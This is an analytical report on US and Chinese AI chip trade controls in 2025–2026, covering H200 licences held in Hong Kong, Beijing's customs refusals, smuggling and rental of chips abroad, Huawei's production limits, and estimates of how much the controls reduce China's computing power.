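### Why the chips were stuck in Hong Kong

Chips waited in Hong Kong because of the combined effect of US and Chinese rules. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The companies were unlikely to get US approval to install these chips in their own data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for deliveries to Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau.

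US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it, but Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland. Hong Kong was therefore the only place, apart from Macau, where a Chinese company could have a licensed H200 and satisfy both governments.

Hong Kong is a poor place to run H200s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 600,000 of them would need about 840 megawatts, close to a tenth of the city's peak electricity demand. Tom's Hardware says the city cannot power them. Beijing's instruction to keep the chips off the mainland was therefore close to a ban on using them.

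### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed data-centre products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

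Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more chips when 600,000 were already waiting, but politics in Washington may have mattered as much. The halt came five days after Huang resigned and one day after BIS announced its remote-access rule. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security policy and export controls that day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

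The decision cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue in the quarter. Nvidia withdrew even though Washington still allowed the sale and neither government had announced a new ban on the H200.

### Did China ban the RTX 5090 D V2?

The press reported that Chinese customs began refusing the RTX 5090 D V2 in May 2026. The following month, however, the Chinese card maker Colorful told the hardware site Wccftech that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

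Colorful is in a good position to know whether it can still get processors for its cards. But it also has an interest in reassuring shops and customers, and it made the statement while showing a new version of the card at a trade fair. A company with parts in stock could keep making cards for months after customs stopped new deliveries.

Both accounts may be accurate. Customs officers can hold up imports on private instructions without the government deciding to ban sales, as happened with the H200. Less than three weeks after publishing the denial, Wccftech repeated the claim that China had rejected the card, in Mujtaba (2026), *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, but offered no new evidence. The card probably faces some difficulty at the border, but a general ban on sales is unproven. Import records or retail stocks from the second half of 2026 would be better evidence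 than either statement.

If customs did let the card through after May, more of the reported million compliant cards could be of this model.

### Why would Beijing refuse chips its companies want?

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. The July 2026 instructions allowed the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and favoured local processors for inference, where they were more competitive. Hostility to American chips alone would not explain that distinction. The Financial Times reported that Beijing kept the remaining H200s off the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. In November 2025 Reuters reported a similar policy that required state-funded data centres at an early stage of construction to use Chinese chips.

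A closely related motive is fear of dependence, which Reuters cites as a reason for the H200 limits. Washington gave Chinese officials good reason for this fear when it stopped H20 sales overnight in April 2025. Three months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, according to the Financial Times, and discouraged H20 purchases soon afterwards. Fear of dependence would lead Beijing to restrict American chips even when Chinese chipmakers could already sell everything they made.

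The evidence that Beijing feared back doors is mixed. Gamers Nexus reported that the Cyberspace Administration had labelled some American graphics processors a security risk and asked for answers. The concern had some basis because American lawmakers had proposed requiring location checks on chips. But the regulator did not publish evidence of a back door in the H20, and Beijing later let its leading AI companies train models on the H200, a chip of the same generation. A government that feared spying through the chips would probably also have banned the resale of smuggled ones. Security is a more convincing reason for keeping American chips out of government systems than for limiting ByteDance to 10,000 chips.

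Beijing may also have been bargaining. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, so chips were already part of the trade talks. After Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the TPP. Holding out seems to have worked, but this does not prove that Beijing planned it. Huang had lobbied for months to sell better chips, and Trump made the offer after a summit with Xi Jinping. If bargaining were the main motive, Beijing would probably have accepted the H200 in large numbers once Washington offered it, unless it was holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

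These motives are compatible, and different agencies may have had different ones. The planning commission is responsible for industrial policy and the Cyberspace Administration for network security. How officials handle the large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 in autumn 2026 will help to test these explanations. Buyers want those cards mainly for inference, so if officials let in hundreds of thousands of them, they now care more about relieving the shortage of computing power than about protecting Chinese inference chips.

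### The seller's control and the buyer's control

US rules apply to a chip even after it crosses borders, and they cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries almost anywhere. China has no similar control over Nvidia's products outside its territory, but it can stop goods at its own customs posts and give instructions to companies that depend on its goodwill, including about what their foreign subsidiaries buy.

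Beijing can use its power more easily within that smaller area. About ten large companies held US licences for the H200, and officials could call their managers to a meeting. Customs could hold a shipment without proving that anyone had broken a rule. BIS, by contrast, has to trace goods that thousands of buyers in dozens of countries have already received. A Chinese refusal can therefore stop a large lawful sale almost completely, as the H20 figures suggest.

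Neither government has much control over purchases that avoid official channels. Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and by the end of October an H200 server cost about three times as much there as a year earlier. Mujtaba's article *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies kept buying restricted Blackwell chips on the black market despite Beijing's policy of putting domestic chips first.

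The legal risks depend on which government has refused. Smuggling a B300 into China breaks US law, but a dealer in Shenzhen can then sell it legally. If Tencent moved its own licensed H200s from Hong Kong to Shenzhen without approval, it could break Chinese customs rules but might still comply with US law if its licence covered the new site. Large companies have more to fear from Beijing in such a case, because they need its permission for many other things.

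Until November 2026, renting chips abroad was a less risky way around both governments' restrictions, because it was mostly lawful and the chips never passed through Chinese customs. It did not conflict with Beijing's instructions on the H200, which were meant to keep foreign hardware off the mainland. Only Washington could close this route, because only US rules applied to the chips in a Malaysian company's data centre.

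## How much do the controls reduce China's computing power?

By the end of 2025, the controls had probably cut the computing power inside China by between a sixth and a little over half. Chinese companies made up for much of the loss by renting chips abroad. In total, they could use about 3 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total. The size of the cut is uncertain because nobody knows how many chips they would have bought without the controls. Since mid-2025, Beijing has also refused many chips that Washington allowed.

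### Adding up the sources

The table's smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI, and its other estimates for 2025 come from ChinaTalk, which published its count in spring 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips imported without a licence | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | almost none |
| Licensed data-centre chips | almost none | – | 20,000–110,000 |
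| Compliant gaming and workstation cards | no estimate | – | up to 300,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | no estimate |
| Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 880,000 from Huawei alone |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | no estimate |
| Total | about 3 million | | |

ChinaTalk used a lower figure for smuggling, which brought its own total to 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague of the author worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare results until they had finished, but the match could be luck because the ranges are so wide.

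Nearly half of the lawful imports were H20s. The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s. China was therefore much better equipped for inference than the total suggests.

The rental figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up reported clusters, the largest being a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, and then allowed for undiscovered deals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound depends on how much capacity cloud companies have left after serving American AI labs, so it is the most that Chinese companies could rent, not evidence that they rented that much.

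Official Chinese statistics provide a rough check on the number of chips in the country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives a capacity of 788 exaflops (billion billion 16-bit operations a second) in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a later government speech that put the figure at 1,590 exaflops by the end of the year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, compared with 2 million in the table. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them, which could explain the difference.

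### China's share of the world total

Published figures for China's share run from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

Lawful imports and Huawei's chips: 1.16 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 6%

With smuggled chips and other Chinese makers: 2.02 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 10%

With chips rented abroad: 3.05 million ÷ 20 million ≈ 15%

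The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. It puts China's share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there, and the United States' share at 72%. American companies also own many chips abroad. Five of them held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

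China's share of the world's computing power probably fell in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents that year, more than the world had at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate of about 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would gain a total of about 1.8 million from Huawei, imports and smuggling, equal to 8% of Nvidia's expected shipments.

### What Chinese chipmakers produce

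The widely reported market shares for 2025, 41% for Chinese makers and 55% for Nvidia, are based on IDC's count of cards shipped (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, 2026). They are not adjusted for the cards' speed. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* breaks down IDC's count by company. The last column of the table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of each maker's total sales so far.

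| Maker | Cards shipped in 2025 | H100-equivalents sold to date |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 44,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 26,000 |
| Others | about 340,000 | 63,000 |

Chinese makers may already have led the market in 2025 when measured by speed. If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards had been H20s, they would have equalled 330,000 H100s. One Huawei Ascend 910C, the company's best chip that year, counts as 0.77 of an H100. Huawei shipped about half of the Chinese cards but accounts for more than three quarters of their computing power.

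Earlier forecasts of Huawei's output were far too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Epoch AI and IDC both put Huawei's actual total at about 800,000. But many of those chips contained foreign parts. TSMC had made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls, and the memory came from South Korea. The forecasters seem to have underestimated Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts more than China's capacity to make its own.

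For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips. The new Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100:

950s: 1,070,000 × 0.51 ≈ 540,000

910Cs: 430,000 × 0.77 ≈ 330,000

Total: about 870,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 of these chips, which contain two dies each. Cambricon hopes to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it needs the same factories and scarce memory as Huawei.

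TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) predicts that domestic products will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That share is easier to reach while Beijing is holding the H200, the main foreign competitor, at the border. TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* describes a Bloomberg survey in which executives were more cautious. They expected domestic products to take 46% of their accelerator budgets over the next year, up from 30%.

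### Older machines

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the United States and its allies keep the most advanced printing machines out of China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

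The extra passes also cause defects. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially with die area. Epoch AI uses the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, 70% of which work. At the same defect rate, larger dies would do much worse:

Working dies at 665 mm²: 0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%

Working dies at 400 mm²: 0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%

In 2026 Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C chip to two of about 400 in the 950. The smaller dies are easier to make, but the 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

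Even so, SMIC's capacity does not seem to limit Huawei's output. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% work, that is enough for about 25 chips at two dies per chip, so a million Ascend 950s would need about 40,000 wafers a year, or roughly 3,300 a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Ascend chips compete for this capacity with phone chips and other customers' orders. Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate of eight months from starting a wafer at SMIC to a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes.

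### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory is harder for Huawei to get. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the US restricted sales in December 2024. A 910C with 128 gigabytes needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to replace imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

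SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese memory alone, around 1% of Nvidia's output. That would be barely more than Huawei makes in 2026, because CXMT's added output would mostly replace memory from the exhausted stockpile.

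This forecast probably understates Huawei's total output, since it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of the 2026 total. But assumptions more favorable to Huawei do not close the gap with Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

### How good are Huawei's chips?

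Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The 950DT, the version for generating text, reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, half as much as a B300. It may also cost half as much, though Epoch AI's $20,000 price is an assumption.

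Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. A version with 8,192 chips was due in late 2026. In that version, messages between distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it works.

Software widens the gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. The 910C's rated speed is 77% of an H100's, but McGuire writes that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

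The size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 holds almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips that Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025.

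### What would China have bought without controls?

The effect of the controls is the difference between the computing power China has and what it would have had without them. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. That share was about 15% while Nvidia could sell its compliant chips there. Without controls, the share could also be around 10%, because Chinese companies have less to spend. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, but he argues that this is largely because the Chinese companies cannot get chips.

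The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips designed by Google or Huawei. Most were Nvidia's. The table is based on the assumption that Chinese chipmakers would have produced the same 0.9 million without the controls.

| China's share of foreign chips | Imports without controls | Total in China without controls | Reduction to the actual 2.02 million |
|---|---|---|---|
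| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 16% |
| 15% | 2.25 million | 3.15 million | 36% |
| 25% | 3.75 million | 4.65 million | 57% |

Adding the million or so chips that Chinese companies rented abroad would eliminate the loss in the first case, nearly eliminate it in the second and leave a loss of about a third in the last. This somewhat overstates how much renting helped, because the companies would have rented some chips even without the controls.

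The assumption about Chinese chipmakers could be wrong in either direction. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC and buying Korean memory, so it might have made more and better chips. But its customers might have bought Nvidia's chips instead.

Beijing's refusals hardly affect this calculation because they began only in mid-2025, but they would matter a great deal if Washington dropped the controls now. The next table applies the same shares to Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

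| China's share of Nvidia's output | Beijing admits every chip | Beijing admits half | Beijing admits a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.15 million | 230,000 |
| 15% | 3.45 million | 1.7 million | 345,000 |
| 25% | 5.75 million | 2.9 million | 575,000 |

If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, China gained at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 from H200s, compliant cards and smuggling. Ending the controls would more than double that if Beijing let in every chip, but if it let in only a tenth, lawful imports would be smaller than what China already gets. The H200's case is closer to the one-tenth scenario, since Beijing let in at most about an eighth of the chips that Washington approved.

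Even the highest demand in the table, a quarter of Nvidia's output, is plausible. That would be about 1.5 million chips, or $59 billion at $40,000 each, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered about $70 billion of RTX Pro 5500s in autumn 2026. But those orders were probably inflated, and Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years.

US policy may have indirectly caused some of Beijing's refusals, since the sudden H20 ban gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust American supply.

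### Shortages and the gap between models

McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after the failed R2 run supports this claim, though a company whose model trails the best has some reason to blame a shortage. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells the replacements, so its claim is weaker evidence than one from a customer trying to use them.

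Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models vary widely. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported that a 2026 Stanford study found China appeared to have "nearly erased" the American lead. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Besides export controls, he cited China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

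The gap in months is weak evidence about chips. According to McGuire, the computing power used to train leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year:

Nine months of growth: 4.2^(9 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.9

If computing power alone explained a nine-month gap between Chinese and American models, Chinese developers would be training their best models with about a third of the computing power their American rivals use. The US share of the world's chips is about seven times China's, and on the same assumption, a sevenfold difference in training power would put Chinese developers about 16 months behind. But a country with fewer chips can still concentrate them on a few models.

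Distillation and better training methods can narrow the gap between Chinese and American models without extra chips, and a Chinese model trained on rented H100s in Malaysia counts toward China's results even though the controls kept those chips out of China. American companies may also hold back their best models, which would make the measured gap too small. Test scores also do not measure how many users a company can serve, which a chip shortage may affect most.

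### The case for tightening

McGuire argues that Huawei's weakness is "evidence that the controls are working". In his view, China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so computing power is the one advantage Washington can protect. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that AI could soon help authoritarian governments repress their citizens and change the balance of power, and that there is little time to secure a lead. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter controls because it competes with Chinese developers.

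The production figures strongly support McGuire on manufacturing. He tested his argument by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which he considered an aggressive estimate. The estimate proved correct, and Huawei still produced only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. So far, the evidence gives less support to his warning about H200 exports. He calculated that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029, but Beijing has let in no more than about 110,000.

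Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what tighter controls could still achieve. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including rented chips, under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces strict limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

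| US policy | American lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would make a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the growth of China's chip industry could matter just as much, since strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth produces the same fivefold US lead as the looser policy with slow growth. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines may therefore matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips.

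### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

ChinaTalk writes that remote access is "effectively rendering export controls on such chips impotent". The account at the end of 2025 gives this view a good deal of support:

Smuggled and rented: 660,000 + 1,030,000 = 1.69 million

Share of the Chinese total: 1.69 million ÷ 3.05 million ≈ 55%

More than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies came through routes that violated the controls or weren't covered by them. The policy failed if it was meant to keep these companies from using advanced American chips at all. It was more successful at keeping them well behind, since they had about 15% of the world's total computing power even when all of these routes are counted.

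ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with China. This argument is unconvincing, because the chips that constantly exchange data with each other are in the same data centre.

Leaks in the export controls can be an argument for closing the gaps or for abandoning the controls. Rhodium Group finds that Washington would have to deal with smuggling and unregulated rental in both of the scenarios the group considers, because a government that wants to sell access to computing power on its own terms also has to stop buyers from getting it elsewhere.

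### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes a similar case, pointing out that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train them. Export controls also push more developers onto Huawei's chips, and those developers' complaints help Huawei improve its software.

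The controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers. But a larger market share does not prove that they make more chips than they otherwise would, because their share also rises when foreign chips leave the market. China's efforts to build its own chips began years before the AI boom. Beijing kept out most H200s even after Washington had licensed them, so lifting the controls might not bring those customers back to Nvidia.

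The controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. So far the limits on supply have mattered more. Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026 but remained below 4% of Nvidia's, and much of the increase relied on foreign memory or came from slower chips. If CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, overcomes the memory shortage, Huawei will benefit much more from the demand the controls create.

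Developers still seem to prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* identifies Zhipu AI as the only notable developer whose training documents recorded the use of Ascend chips. But developers gave no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of leading models, and Chinese companies may prefer not to disclose training on restricted chips.

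### Do sales preserve influence?

Huang also argues that sales keep China dependent on American technology, which could give Washington leverage. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products, but Beijing is also aware of the dependence. AI Central describes the H200 offer as access to hardware that the Chinese government "had already committed to replacing". Chips that Beijing leaves in a Hong Kong warehouse give Washington little of that leverage.

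Rhodium Group's rental scenario is a stronger version of the argument. If Chinese companies rented from American cloud providers, Beijing could not stop the chips at customs, and Washington could cut off access later. But the US lead in computing power would be smaller in 2030, at 3 to 5 times instead of 5 to 17. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how AI develops. If systems that can build their own successors arrive within a few years, the computing power that Chinese developers gain in the meantime could matter more than any later threat to withdraw it. If progress is slower, Washington would have more time to use its leverage, but China would also have more time to replace the chips.
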